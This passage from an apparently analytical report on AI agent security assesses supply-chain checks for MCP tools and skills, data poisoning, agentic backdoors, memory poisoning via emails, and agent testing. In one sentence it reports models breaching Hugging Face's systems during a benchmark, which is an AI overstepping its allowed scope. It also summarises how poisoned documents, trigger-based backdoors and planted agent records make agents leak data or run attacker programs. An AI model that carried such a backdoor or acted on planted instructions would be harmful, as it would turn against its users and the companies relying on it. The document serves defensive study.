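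Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, tested four popular host applications: Cursor, Windsurf, Claude Desktop and Cline. Attacks through tool descriptions worked on all four. The hosts carried out the model's tool calls without independently checking the tool or its inputs. Li and Gao ran each test only five times per combination of host and model, so the results show that the attacks were possible but not how often they would succeed.

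One of the failures required no attacker. When two servers offered an email tool with the same name, the model chose one server's tool and Cursor called the other's. Valid signatures on both tools would not have prevented this error.

### What scans of MCP servers found

Several research teams have scanned public MCP servers to find out how common such problems are. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) was the first large study. Li and Gao then covered more registries, and Kraishan took a census of the official registry in August 2026.

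| Scan | Servers scanned | Method | Conventional flaws | Agent-specific flaws | Check for false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hasan and colleagues | 583 with at least ten stars on GitHub, out of 1,899 collected; 73 of them for tool poisoning | SonarQube, a general code scanner; mcp-scan for tool descriptions | 7.2% | 5.5% with suspected tool poisoning | Reviewers checked how the flaws were grouped, not whether they were real |
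| Li and Gao | Servers from four registries, out of 67,057 collected from six | Semgrep, a code scanner; lists of suspicious phrases for descriptions | 833 servers, or 1.2% to 4.4% depending on the registry | 18 servers with suspicious descriptions | 37 of 41 flawed servers confirmed by hand |
| Kraishan | 14,353 of the 21,643 in the official registry | 31 text patterns | 11.1% with a high-severity finding, about 7.6% after correction | No tool poisoning found | 165 of 294 findings confirmed by hand |

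The 5.5% figure for tool poisoning, which later papers often repeat, comes from about four servers out of 73. Given sampling error alone, the true rate could be anywhere from 2% to 13%, and nobody reported checking whether the four cases were real. The larger scans found far less. Most of Li and Gao's 18 cases were demonstrations, including a server built to teach people about such flaws. Crude tool poisoning is evidently rare in public registries, but both larger scans searched source code for telltale phrases, so they would miss subtly worded attacks.

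Kraishan's corrections show how much a raw scanner count can overstate a flaw's frequency. The scanner flagged possible command injection, in which input runs as a command, in 1.06% of servers. Most of the flagged cases Kraishan checked by hand were false alarms, and the corrected figure was 0.18%. The corrected estimates are more reliable than the raw ones, although one person did all the labelling and the correction doesn't add flaws the scanner missed.

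The remaining flaws are mostly familiar. In Hasan and colleagues' scan, the most common was a password or key left in the code, which affected 3.6% of servers. Kraishan most often found servers open to the network with inadequate access restrictions, at about 6.8% after correction. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) tested 414 live servers in July 2026 and found 68 reportable flaws, including SQL injection. Of those servers, 91.8% had no OAuth authentication, though a server that offers only public data may not need it.

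Public servers also change and disappear quickly. In the three days between two of Padilla's measurements, 41.6% of the confirmed servers disappeared. Kraishan compared successive versions of 8,900 servers and found that 40.6% had changed their description or destination while keeping the same identifiers. Many of these changes were rewritten descriptions, which are often harmless. More worrying, 370 servers kept their names but moved to a different host. Kraishan assumes most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor an installed client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

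The official registry does not record tool definitions, so its history can't show how often the tools themselves changed. To check whether its payment tool still has the description it approved, a company has to keep its own copy of that description.

### Flaws that appear only when tools work together

A tool can pass every check and still be dangerous when combined with another. Zha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Smith in Action*, give the example of a server with one tool that writes files and another that runs commands. The second tool blocks dangerous commands but doesn't examine the contents of the files it runs, so a dangerous command can run if the first tool has written it to a file. Neither tool's code calls the other, so an ordinary map of the program doesn't show the connection, which arises only when a model or a user calls them in sequence.

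Zha and colleagues combined code analysis with a language model to look for such sequences in 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools. Of the 27,123 possible flaws they reported, 31% depended on a combination of tools. They tried to reproduce 150 of the reports in a sandbox and confirmed 124, including 19 of the 20 that involved combinations. When they tested only the final tool from each of those 19 combinations, the harmful effect never occurred.

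The 31% is a share of reports, not of servers, and 20 cases are a small sample. The study also considered only tools on the same server. The invoice assistant uses three servers, probably from different suppliers, and no supplier could test its tools with the others'. *Scan Before You Install* (2026) describes a similar gap for skills. It reports no known open-source scanner that both checks a skill by itself and assesses whether adding it to those already installed would create a new way for an attacker to get in.

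### Why the figures for skills vary so much

Estimates of the share of skills that are dangerous range from well under 1% to over 40%, partly because the scanners check for different things. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, scanned 31,132 skills using code patterns, text classifiers and a language model, and flagged 26.1%. About half of the flagged skills showed only poor practice, such as unpinned dependencies. Patterns that could leak data appeared in 13.3% of all skills, excessive privileges in 11.8% and prompt injection in 0.7%. In a test on 200 hand-labelled skills, 86.7% of the scanner's alarms were correct, though a correct alarm could mean carelessness rather than malice, and the scanner found 82.5% of the vulnerable skills.

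In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) collected 238,180 skills and compared the scanners that marketplaces use with two of their own. The scanners flagged between 3.8% and 41.9% of skills. Of the 27,111 skills that the same five scanners examined, 8,402 were flagged by at least one scanner, but only 33 were flagged by all five.

Holzbauer and colleagues took 2,887 cases that two scanners both rated serious and checked whether each skill fitted the software project around it. For instance, a skill that reads passwords looks less suspicious in a password manager's project. Only 15 cases, or 0.52%, still looked suspicious.

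This suggests that most alarms are false, but the check had to exclude the marketplace ClawHub because its skills have no surrounding project to examine. ClawHavoc, a large campaign of malicious skills, targeted ClawHub. *Scan Before You Install* cites a count of 1,184 malicious packages from that campaign, while *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites Cisco's estimate of more than 800, or about 20% of the marketplace. The percentage probably dates from when ClawHub was much smaller, since Holzbauer and colleagues counted 18,412 skills there in March 2026.

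The strictest test ran the skills to see what they did. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) picked out 4,287 of 98,380 skills for their suspicious patterns and ran them in isolated containers with fake passwords as bait. Two researchers reviewed the 762 that behaved suspiciously and confirmed 157 as malicious, 0.16% of the original 98,380. The marketplaces removed all 157. The true number is probably higher, because many of the unconfirmed candidates contained code that the short test never triggered.

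Among those 157 skills, 84.2% of the flaws were in the plain-language instruction file and 8.5% were in code. Only about a third of the flaws were attempts to manipulate the agent or leak data through its instructions. In many of the others, attackers pursued older aims, such as stealing passwords or running code from elsewhere, by writing instructions for an agent.

Scanners can detect known attacks well but still miss many others. *MalSkillBench* (2026) tested them on 3,944 malicious skills, most of them generated for the benchmark. The malware-scanning service VirusTotal caught 21.6% of these, but 87.9% of the 703 that came from real marketplaces. Two accounts published 81% of those 703, so a scanner that could detect only a couple of campaigns would still score well on them.

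### What the balance of flaws means for the three views

The scans of MCP servers mostly support extending existing standards. A company could deal with most of what Kraishan found by requiring authentication, keeping passwords out of code and pinning its dependencies, none of which is specific to agents.

Skills and combinations of tools are better reasons for agent-specific guidance. A security team that treats a skill's instruction file as documentation will skip the place where most of the flaws in malicious skills are, and one that tests tools one at a time will miss problems that arise when tools are combined. These gaps are substantial, but a standards body could fill them by adding to its existing supply-chain controls.

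The evidence is least relevant to the view that the model itself must be secured. A more resistant model would help against poisoned tool descriptions. These seem to be rare in public registries, but one in a widely used tool could affect more companies than hundreds of badly configured but unused servers. The scans also looked for flaws in the tools, while much indirect prompt injection arrives in content returned by tools that have no flaws themselves.

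### Which checks carry over

Each of the ordinary checks is still useful for the invoice assistant, but most need to cover more than code.

| Check | What carries over | What has to change |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | A list of outside components and their versions | Add the model, each MCP server, every tool definition and every skill; log which ones the assistant used in each task |
| Pinning | Fixed versions and hashes for local servers and skills | For a remote server, record its address and a hash of its tool definitions, and block changed tools until someone reviews them |
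| Signing | Proof of who published a component | Sign tool descriptions and skill instructions as well as code |
| Registry | Installation only from approved sources | Store copies instead of links, and keep every version of the tool definitions |
| Scanning | Searches for known flaws and leaked passwords | Read instructions as well as code, test tools together, and scan again after each change |

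The inventory, sometimes called an AI bill of materials, is the easiest check to extend to tools chosen while the agent runs. The company has to keep updating it, because a list made at release would miss any skill the assistant installed later. The other checks also depend on the inventory, since the company can't pin or scan a tool it doesn't know about.

Kraishan recommends pinning, in which clients record a server's host and package hashes on first use and warn the user about any later difference. This gives no protection if the server was malicious from the start, and it could create a lot of work. In Kraishan's data, 37,160 updates produced 16,627 changes to descriptions, packages or addresses, or about 45 per 100 updates. If the company's team had to review every change, consent fatigue could soon set in. Only about one in 84 updates moved a server to a different host, so the team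 could realistically investigate each of those moves. Reviewing changes to tool definitions would add to the work, but nobody can estimate by how much without a record of those changes.

Many marketplaces also have an old weakness. They store links to GitHub projects instead of copies, so if a developer renames or deletes an account, someone else may be able to register the old name and take over the link. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills exposed in this way, one of which had 2,032 downloads. Li and Gao found 304 renamed accounts that attackers could reclaim to hijack MCP servers. Holzbauer and colleagues recommend storing unchangeable copies of skills, retiring abandoned names and requiring stronger authentication from publishers. Hasan and colleagues want registries to scan servers automatically, and they want the standard databases of software flaws to include flaws specific to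 MCP.

None of these checks would catch a genuine tool that returns hostile content. An assistant's email server might come from a reputable vendor, carry a valid signature and be unchanged since the security team approved it. If a fraudster writes to the supplier folder, the server will still deliver the message to the model. The server is meant to pass on text from strangers, so a supply-chain check would find nothing wrong with it. The company using the assistant has to rely on the model's resistance to hostile content or on controls such as CaMeL's labels.

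A dishonest operator could also change what a remote tool does without changing its description. The definition's hash would still match, and the description's signature would still be valid. The company could prevent this by running its own copy of the server, but a payment service usually has to run on the provider's machines. The company then depends on its contract with the provider and on checking the results, as it does with other outside services.

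### Evidence that would settle the question

Incident reports would need to record which tools an agent had loaded, where each came from and whether any had changed since approval. Better use of ordinary supply-chain checks would prevent many of the losses if most involved leaked passwords, unapproved servers or changed tools. If most involved approved, unchanged tools that returned hostile content, improving those checks would help little, and the money would do more good elsewhere.

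If registries kept every version of their tool definitions, researchers could run a second test. They could replay a year of changes against different pinning rules and count how many malicious changes each rule would have blocked, how many harmless ones it would have delayed and how many hours of review it would have required. A year of changes may include few malicious ones, so the researchers would probably have to plant some.

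Scanners need a similar test on sets of tools from different suppliers, including some dangerous combinations. People other than the scanners' developers should build the test and confirm each flaw by triggering it. Until such a test exists, a company can reduce the problem by giving the invoice assistant a short list of approved tools and turning off its ability to find more. The assistant's job is narrow enough for that to work, but much of a general-purpose agent's value may come from finding new tools.

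## Which protections for training data carry over to agents?

The model inside the invoice assistant is also an outside component, but the company can't inspect it the way it can inspect a tool, and nobody in the accounts department has seen its training data. Most of the established protections for training data in model security rely on someone checking the data before the model learns from it. An agent keeps taking in data after training, whenever it looks up a document or saves a note.

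### How developers protect training data

The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), which the agency wrote with CISA, the FBI and security agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK, recommends protections at each stage from collection to the finished model:

1. Record sources. The developer logs where each piece of data came from and every later change. The log should be a signed, append-only ledger, so that people can add entries but can't quietly alter old ones.
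2. Control access. Only the people and programs that need to change the data can do so.
3. Hash and sign. The developer hashes the data, and whoever revises it signs the new version, much as with software components. If the database fails this check at the start of a training run, the developer should stop and audit it.
4. Filter. Software looks for statistical outliers, duplicates and suspicious material, and removes them before training.
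5. Test. The developer tests the trained model, and tests it again whenever new data goes into it.

Hashes work well against one attack on public datasets that are lists of links. Anyone who buys an expired domain on the list can change what its links lead to, and the NSA and its partners put the cost of poisoning one such dataset at as little as $60. If the list includes a hash of each original file, the developer can discard any file that no longer matches. Hashes don't help if the data was already bad when they were made, as when an attacker edits Wikipedia shortly before a scheduled snapshot.

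Data from general web crawls is harder to protect because it has no trusted curator and no original version to compare it with. The agencies advise organisations that can't check such data properly not to use it for now. This is hard to do because developers train most language models largely on web crawls. A company that rents a model can ask the developer to certify that the training data contained no known compromised material, but this covers only poisoned data that somebody has already found.

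### A fixed number of documents or a fixed share

The guidance also suggests adding clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned samples. This would work if an attacker had to control a certain share of the data, as earlier research had assumed. Five months later, a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published evidence against that assumption.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They randomly mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though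 the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

The table compares that result with the older assumption that an attacker needs 0.1% of the data. The document counts in the third row are calculated from the poisoned documents' average length of 1,680 tokens.

| | 600 million parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 12 billion tokens | 260 billion tokens |
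| Poisoned documents that would make up 0.1% | About 7,100 | About 155,000 |
| Poisoned documents that were enough in the experiment | 250 | 250 |
| Share of the data in those 250 documents | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |

The attacker needs a fixed number of poisoned documents, so each increase in training data provides more places to plant the same few hundred. If the attack instead required a fixed share of the data, larger models would be safer, because the attacker would have to plant far more text. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a model to a task, where raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples made little difference to how many poisoned samples the attack needed.

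Producing gibberish is a narrow behaviour, though, and the team chose it partly because it is easy to measure before a model has learned to follow instructions. They didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean data slowly weakened the effect.

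Adding clean data may still protect a model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse models became at predicting clean text as the share of corrupted data, ε, increased. The loss roughly followed a power law, Cε^a, where C and a depended on the model's size and how long it had trained. So outnumbering poisoned samples with clean ones seems to be a sound defense against data that makes a model worse overall, but a much weaker one against a backdoor.

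### From planted text to harmful actions

A backdoor that makes an agent act for an attacker is a more serious threat than one that makes it produce gibberish, which a user would soon notice. In October 2026, Hu, Hu and colleagues showed in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that poisoning the data used in pretraining, the first stage of a model's training, can create such a backdoor. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch with 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's program when a trigger appeared.

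The attack worked better on larger models. It succeeded at least once in 32 tries on 13.1% of test prompts for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest when the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, the figure for the largest model was only 10.5%. Later clean training barely weakened the backdoor in the largest model. The backdoor also didn't show up on general benchmarks, where poisoned models of that size scored 58.5% and clean ones 58.3%.

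These results don't show that 250 documents can make an agent run an attacker's program. A 0.1% share was roughly 500,000 documents in this experiment. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500, the rare trigger still worked on 1.4% of prompts, but that figure comes from a single training run, and the trigger worked less often in a run with 20 times as much poison. Every model trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the experiment can't show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share matters more for harmful actions.

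An attacker would also have to get the documents into the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often comments on public web pages would get that far. The researchers simulated the process by replacing existing comments in crawled copies of pages rather than on live websites. They detected comments on 3.4% of pages, 71.9% of the planted comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those passed the quality filters, for a combined chance of about 0.13% per page. Filtering stopped most of the planted text, but the researchers estimate that an attacker who tried between 100,000 and a million pages could still get 250 documents through, which they consider feasible with automated commenting. Poisoned text in automated advertisements was unlikely to get in.

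Graf and colleagues also trained models on planted comments that favoured one company over another. Their larger models lost more of this bias in later clean training. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million kept under 15%. Hu and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with larger models more vulnerable after clean training. This may be because a mild preference and a memorised command behave differently. Both studies used models far smaller than the best commercial ones.

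### Four places where an agent takes in data

An attacker could plant malicious data in places other than the pretraining data. The invoice assistant's developer might fine-tune its model on records of agents doing similar work, each showing the input an agent received and what it did next. Once in use, the assistant also reads from its own memory and from a retrieval store, which is the collection of documents it searches.

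| Where data enters | Who can write to it | When someone can check it | How long bad data lasts | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Anyone whose text ends up in a web crawl, and anyone who supplies a dataset | Before training | As long as anyone uses the model or another model built on it | Delete the data and train again; more clean training may only weaken the effect |
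| Records of agents' actions | The people or agents who make the records, and anyone whose pages or tools those agents read | Before each round of fine-tuning | As long as the fine-tuned model is in use | Return to the earlier model and fine-tune it again without the bad records |
| Retrieval store | Staff, connected systems, and outsiders whose documents the company adds | When a document arrives or changes | Until someone corrects or deletes it | Delete the document and update the search index |
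| Memory | The agent, under the influence of anything it reads | At the moment of writing, often with no person involved | Until someone deletes the note, possibly through many later tasks | Delete the note and everything the agent derived from it |

Bad data in pretraining is the hardest to remove, but an outsider has the least control over whether it gets in. An outsider can more easily put bad data in an agent's memory, where a single email may be enough to plant a false note. The company can delete that note in seconds, but only if it knows the note is there.

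### Poisoned records of agents' actions

Fine-tuning takes far less data than pretraining, so each poisoned record has more influence. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) added poisoned records to two sets of training data, aiming to make an agent leak a user's information when it met a trigger. One set had about 4,000 records of shop assistants using tools, and the other had about 45,000 steps from agents using websites.

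For the tool-using agent, 40 poisoned records had no effect, 80 made the attack succeed about 1% of the time, and 100 made it succeed 97% of the time. For the web agent, 454 poisoned records, 1% of the total, produced an attack success rate of 99%. The poisoned agents did their ordinary tasks as well as clean ones did, so a company watching only for poor performance would not have noticed the attack.

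Boisvert and colleagues also tested an attacker who has no direct access to the training data. Developers often collect records by running a strong model on tasks, then train a cheaper model to imitate it. If the strong model follows an instruction planted on a web page, the record of that mistake becomes a training example. Training on such records raised the rate at which the cheaper models followed the same instruction from 17% to 100% in tool-using tasks and from 41% to about 92% in web tasks.

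A company's source log would correctly show that its own agent had made these records. To reveal the problem, the log would also have to list the pages and tool results the agent had read.

Filters did poorly. Of four programs that screened the directly poisoned records, none caught more than 8%, and the one that caught the most also flagged over half the clean records in that set. One program did much better on the records from planted web pages, catching 69% with no false alarms. But that would still have left more than 370 of the 1,242 records, and the attack had begun to work with 225 in the earlier web experiment.

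Later training didn't solve the problem either. The team took models trained on data with poison rates of 25% or 50% and trained them further on thousands of clean samples, but the attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time. In another test, they took a model trained on less heavily poisoned data and rewarded it only for finishing its tasks. Its task success rose from 35% to 45%, while the attack success rate stayed above 99%. Nothing in the reward discouraged the leak, since the agent could leak the data and still finish the task.

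### Retrieval stores and memory

A retrieval store can be fairly easy to protect if it holds only documents the company wrote. Staff can approve each document before the assistant reads it, and deleting one doesn't require retraining the model. But the invoice assistant's store might also hold contracts, price lists and delivery terms from suppliers. If the assistant searches the web, the company can't control what it finds.

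Evidence on how easily outsiders could poison such a store is limited. AgentPoison, an influential attack from 2024, targeted agents' memories and knowledge bases, but it assumed the attacker could write to them directly. A supplier who can only send documents and hope that the company files them has a harder task.

Researchers have also sometimes overstated the danger to memory, for similar reasons. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticises earlier attacks that needed access to the memory store or the user's account. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) notes that a well-known attack reportedly got its content into memory over 95% of the time, but mostly in idealised conditions. *MemPoison* (May 2026) adds that earlier attacks fail against agents that choose which information to store.

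Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, assumed a more realistic attacker, who could only place content in things the agent would read, such as emails, web pages and files. They describe four ways an agent can save something to memory: it follows an instruction to remember it, applies a standing rule to keep useful facts, summarises a long conversation, or turns a finished task into a reusable procedure. They then ran 3,240 test cases on two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, which used the same language model. In each case, they first checked whether the agent had saved the attacker's content, then started a new session to see whether the saved content affected what the agent did.

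| | OpenClaw | HERMES |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that got content into memory | 34% | 67% |
| Saved notes that affected a later session | 17% | 65% |
| Attacks that achieved both, averaged over attack types | About 5% | About 43% |

The last row gives the product of the two rates for each type of attack, averaged across types. Both agents used the same model, so the gap must come mostly from the software around it. HERMES saves information more readily and loads its memory at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw reads its memory only when it runs a search. The difference was largest for false facts that looked like ordinary company policy, of which HERMES saved 64.5% and OpenClaw 8.3%.

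The best of the four prompt-injection filters that Dash and colleagues tested detected 68% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless content. It caught 84% of the attacks with telltale signs, such as an explicit command to remember something, but only 42.5% of those that looked like normal information. Retraining the filters on memory attacks helped little. *MemPoison* (2026), a July benchmark with the same short title as the May paper, similarly found that checks on new memories were much less effective against attacks that went beyond simple corruption.

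These rates would probably differ with other models or setups. Dash and colleagues tested only one model, and in the email and web cases they gave the agent the content in a block labelled as untrusted instead of having it fetch the content itself. The label might have made the agent more careful than it would be in ordinary use.

### Which protections still work

Source records carry over well, and may be more useful for an agent's memory than for pretraining data. A web crawl contains billions of pages by unknown authors, but the software around the invoice assistant can identify which email or document the assistant has just read. Suppose a supplier claims in an email that the company has agreed to pay without proof of delivery, and the assistant saves this as company policy. If the note is labeled with the source email, the software can block its use as policy, and an investigator can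 later find every other note from the same sender. Dash and colleagues recommend such labels but didn't test them.

The assistant has to preserve the source labels when it condenses 50 messages into one summary. Under the cautious labelling rule used with CaMeL, one supplier email would make the whole summary untrusted. Separate summaries for trusted and untrusted material would be better, though the assistant would lose some of the connections between them. A source label also doesn't show that content is harmless. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, argues more generally that source records, signatures and hashes make a system more transparent but don't establish that it will behave safely.

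Access control needs some changes before it can protect an assistant's memory. A developer can list the people allowed to change a training set, but the assistant writes to memory itself, with permission, and the attacker only influences what it writes. The company therefore has to restrict what the assistant may save as well as who may write. It could let the assistant remember that a supplier prefers replies in German, but keep bank details and payment rules in the accounting system, where only staff can change them. OpenClaw's lower rates are encouraging, but the two agents differ in too many ways to show how much a stricter rule would achieve alone.

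Hashes and signatures help protect a retrieval store because they show whether someone has altered an approved contract. They help less with memory, because if the assistant writes a false note and the software signs it, the signature shows only that nobody has changed the note since.

Versioning, or keeping dated copies that a company can restore, carries over very well. The NSA and its partners recommend storing each lasting change to training data as a new entry. A company that did the same with its assistant's memory could restore the version from before a false note was added, then add back the good notes made since. Removing bad data from a model, by comparison, can require retraining it.

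Filtering before use carries over worst. A developer can spend months cleaning a training set because the set stops changing when training begins. The assistant, however, reads new emails every morning, after any such check has finished. The company can run a filter on each email or new note, but the filter has only seconds to classify it and often lacks the necessary facts. For example, it can't determine from an email whether the company really agreed to waive proof of delivery.

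Tests of the finished model have a similar weakness. Backdoors are already hard to detect this way because the tester doesn't know the trigger. Boisvert and colleagues tried a tool that inspects a model's internal activity, and it flagged every attack but also at least 97% of harmless tasks. Memory adds another problem. An assistant that the company tested in March may have hundreds of new notes by June, and these could change what it does even though the model is the same. The company would need to repeat some tests on the assistant with its current memory.

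### Clean training data and prompt injection

Clean training data would not stop a model from following instructions in an email. In Boisvert and colleagues' experiment, the cheaper models followed the planted instruction in 17% and 41% of tasks before any training on the poisoned records. Poisoned training made them far more vulnerable, so clean data helps, but the original weakness came from the way such models process text.

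A framework that covered only training data would therefore leave an agent exposed. A company that followed it closely might keep thorough records of where its model's data came from but still have no plan for handling an email written to manipulate the agent.

In *Securing Agentic AI Systems*, Arora and Hastings (2025) argue that several existing frameworks, including ENISA's and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, do not account for systems that keep making decisions on their own. The data layer of their proposed framework still relies on familiar protections, including source records, integrity checks and access control. The main change is that these protections also cover logs of an agent's interactions and its stored memory, as well as training data. They evaluated the framework by comparing it with the attack tactics in MITRE ATLAS, so there is no measure yet of how many attacks it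 would stop.

Existing guidance on training data needs extending in much the same way. Its advice on source records, write access and versions would apply to memory and retrieval stores with fairly small changes. For prompt injection, the company has to rely on the model's own resistance and on controls on what the assistant can do. For backdoors, Hu and colleagues similarly consider it more practical to check an agent's actions before they run, with sandboxes, narrow permissions and human approval for risky commands, because nobody can guarantee clean pretraining data.

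### Tests that are still missing

For pretraining, the main unknown is whether harmful actions depend on the number of poisoned documents, as gibberish output does, or on their share of the data. Hu and colleagues kept the total amount of data constant. A study that varied it would help, provided every model then went through the same clean training. It would also need several runs at low levels of poison, where the existing results are too noisy to trust. If the number is what matters, developers can't rely on larger datasets for protection, and filters will have to catch nearly every poisoned document. Only model developers could check whether the pattern holds at commercial scale.

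Source labels on memory need a direct test. Researchers could give the same agent three kinds of memory: one without labels, one with labels, and one with labels and strict rules about what the agent may save. The attackers should know about the defence and reach the agent only through ordinary emails, pages and documents. The researchers should also count the useful notes each version lost, because an agent could avoid memory poisoning by remembering nothing. Retrieval stores need the same kind of test, with attackers who can submit a document but can't choose whether the company files it.

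A company could easily test removal without researchers. Its security team could plant a harmless false note in a copy of the assistant, let the copy work for a month, and then ask colleagues to find and delete the note and everything that came from it. If they deleted the note but the false claim remained in a summary or a saved procedure, the company would know its source records were incomplete.

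## Do software testing and incident response work for agents?

The company's security team tests the invoice portal before each release and follows an incident-response plan if an attacker gets in anyway. Both practices depend on the software behaving the same way when testers repeat a request or investigators recreate a failure to find its cause, but an agent may act differently the second time.

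### What ordinary tests establish

| Method | What it can establish for the invoice portal | What it misses in the invoice assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Code scanning: a program searches the source code for known kinds of flaw | Whether the code contains risky patterns, such as SQL commands built from a supplier's text | Anything outside the code, including the model's choices |
| Penetration testing: people attack the running system with the owner's permission | That certain ways in exist, or that skilled people found none in the time they had | An attack that fails for the testers and works for someone else a week later |
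| Regression tests: software repeats a fixed set of requests after each change | That features and earlier fixes still work | A failure that happens only on some runs |

Suppose the assistant wrongly pays a held invoice on 2% of runs. A single regression test would pass 98% of the time, and 20 repeats would all pass about 67% of the time. The team would need 149 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. If an update doubled the failure rate from 1% to 2%, the team would need about 2,300 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level.

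The software around the model is easier to test. The team can replace the model with a script that requests every payment the rules forbid, then check that the payment system refuses them all. This ordinary software test gives a repeatable result and covers the worst requests a misled model could make, as long as the team has thought to include them. It doesn't detect harmful payments that the rules allow.

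Security practitioners disagree about how much such controls can achieve. ReversingLabs, a software security company, quotes Larry Maccherone, the founder of Lumenize, who says that nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance because the agent generates it afresh on every run. He wants companies to focus on noticing failures quickly and adapting. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which sells identity software, replies in effect that permissions can be deterministic even when the model isn't. Noticing failures quickly works for mistakes that a clerk can correct, such as a badly worded reply to a supplier, but it helps much less when a payment has already left the bank.

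### What benchmarks and red teams add

An agent benchmark runs the whole agent on a set of tasks, often with simulated email and bank accounts, and checks both what the agent did and what it wrote. It would catch an assistant that sends a polite reply but also makes a bad payment. Developers can repeat each task, so they can report a failure rate instead of a single pass. Red teams add attackers who learn from their failures, and the result depends heavily on the attackers' skill. Anthropic found that a better-trained attacker broke far more of its coding tests.

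In their review of the responses to NIST, Wallsten and Oh Lam report that Google asked for benchmarks designed for agents. Researchers at Princeton argued that critical infrastructure needs reliability of 99.9% to 99.999%, well above what today's agents achieve. An assistant that handled 200 invoices a day would make a mistake about every five days at 99.9% reliability and about every 500 days at 99.999%. Confirming the higher figure would take roughly 300,000 independent runs without an error. Even then, the figure would describe reliability in ordinary work, whereas an attacker would look for cases where the assistant fails.

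A passing result also applies only to the combination of model, instructions, tools and data that the team tested, and any of these can change afterwards. Ordinary software depends on outside services too, but testers can keep most of a release fixed. For an agent, the team would have to record the version of each part with the test result and repeat the tests when a part changes. Running thousands of tests every time a note is added to the agent's memory would be impractical. A reasonable compromise might be to run a small set of tests daily and the full set whenever the model or tools change.

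Testing a capable agent can cause an incident, as when OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face's systems during a benchmark. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) advises developers to expect that agents will often find and exploit badly configured security. It recommends that both people and AI systems red-team the controls, but that AI systems do so only where actions outside the agreed scope couldn't harm critical systems.

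### Naming and scoring flaws

Three linked systems help security teams track software flaws. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) gives each publicly disclosed flaw a number. Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) sorts flaws by type, such as SQL injection. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10, based on how hard a flaw is to exploit and how much damage it could do to confidentiality, integrity and availability.

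An agent flaw fits existing systems for cataloguing vulnerabilities when it belongs to a particular product and the maker can fix it. Microsoft gave EchoLeak the number CVE-2025-32711 and a severity score of 9.3. CWE has an entry for software that fails to neutralise input before passing it to a language model. The model's general tendency to follow instructions in emails fits less well, because no new version removes it and every product built on the model shares it. A CVE entry for the model might never close, while separate entries for each product would create many near-duplicates.

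Scoring is harder still. CVSS 4.0 lets an analyst record whether an attack depends on particular conditions, but not how likely it is to succeed, so an injection that works 1% of the time could get the same score as one that works 60% of the time. The damage also depends on the agent's tools. A company adjusting CVSS scores for its own environment could rate the same flaw as minor in an assistant that only reads invoices and serious in one that requests payments. It would have to revise the score whenever it gave the agent a new tool.

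Flaws can also be more severe together than their separate scores suggest. Suwansathit and colleagues found three flaws in the OpenClaw agent framework, each rated moderate or high, that together let an attacker without a login run code on the host computer. Analysts can use CVSS to score such a chain, but only after someone notices that the flaws can be combined.

OWASP is developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). *OWASP*, an online profile of the foundation, describes version 0.8, from March 2026, as the first AI-specific scoring system to extend CVSS 4.0. Building on CVSS makes sense because companies already use its scores to decide what to fix first. To be useful for agents, the score would need to reflect how often an attack works and what the agent can do afterwards, and two analysts scoring the same flaw would need to get similar results. Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy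 Network have separately asked NIST for a database of AI vulnerabilities modelled on CVE.

### OpenClaw's 470 advisories

In the largest published analysis of flaws in a single agent framework, most were ordinary security mistakes. Suwansathit and colleagues sorted the 470 security advisories filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026 by the part of the system where each flaw occurred.

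| Part of the system | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway, which connects the other parts and checks credentials | 121 | 25.7% |
| Connections to messaging services | 119 | 25.3% |
| Filter that decides which commands may run | 77 | 16.4% |
| Handling of tool calls | 69 | 14.7% |
| Sandbox boundary | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plugins and skills | 28 | 6.0% |
| The model's context | 11 | 2.3% |
| Host computer, link to the model provider, and messages between agents | 6 | 1.3% |

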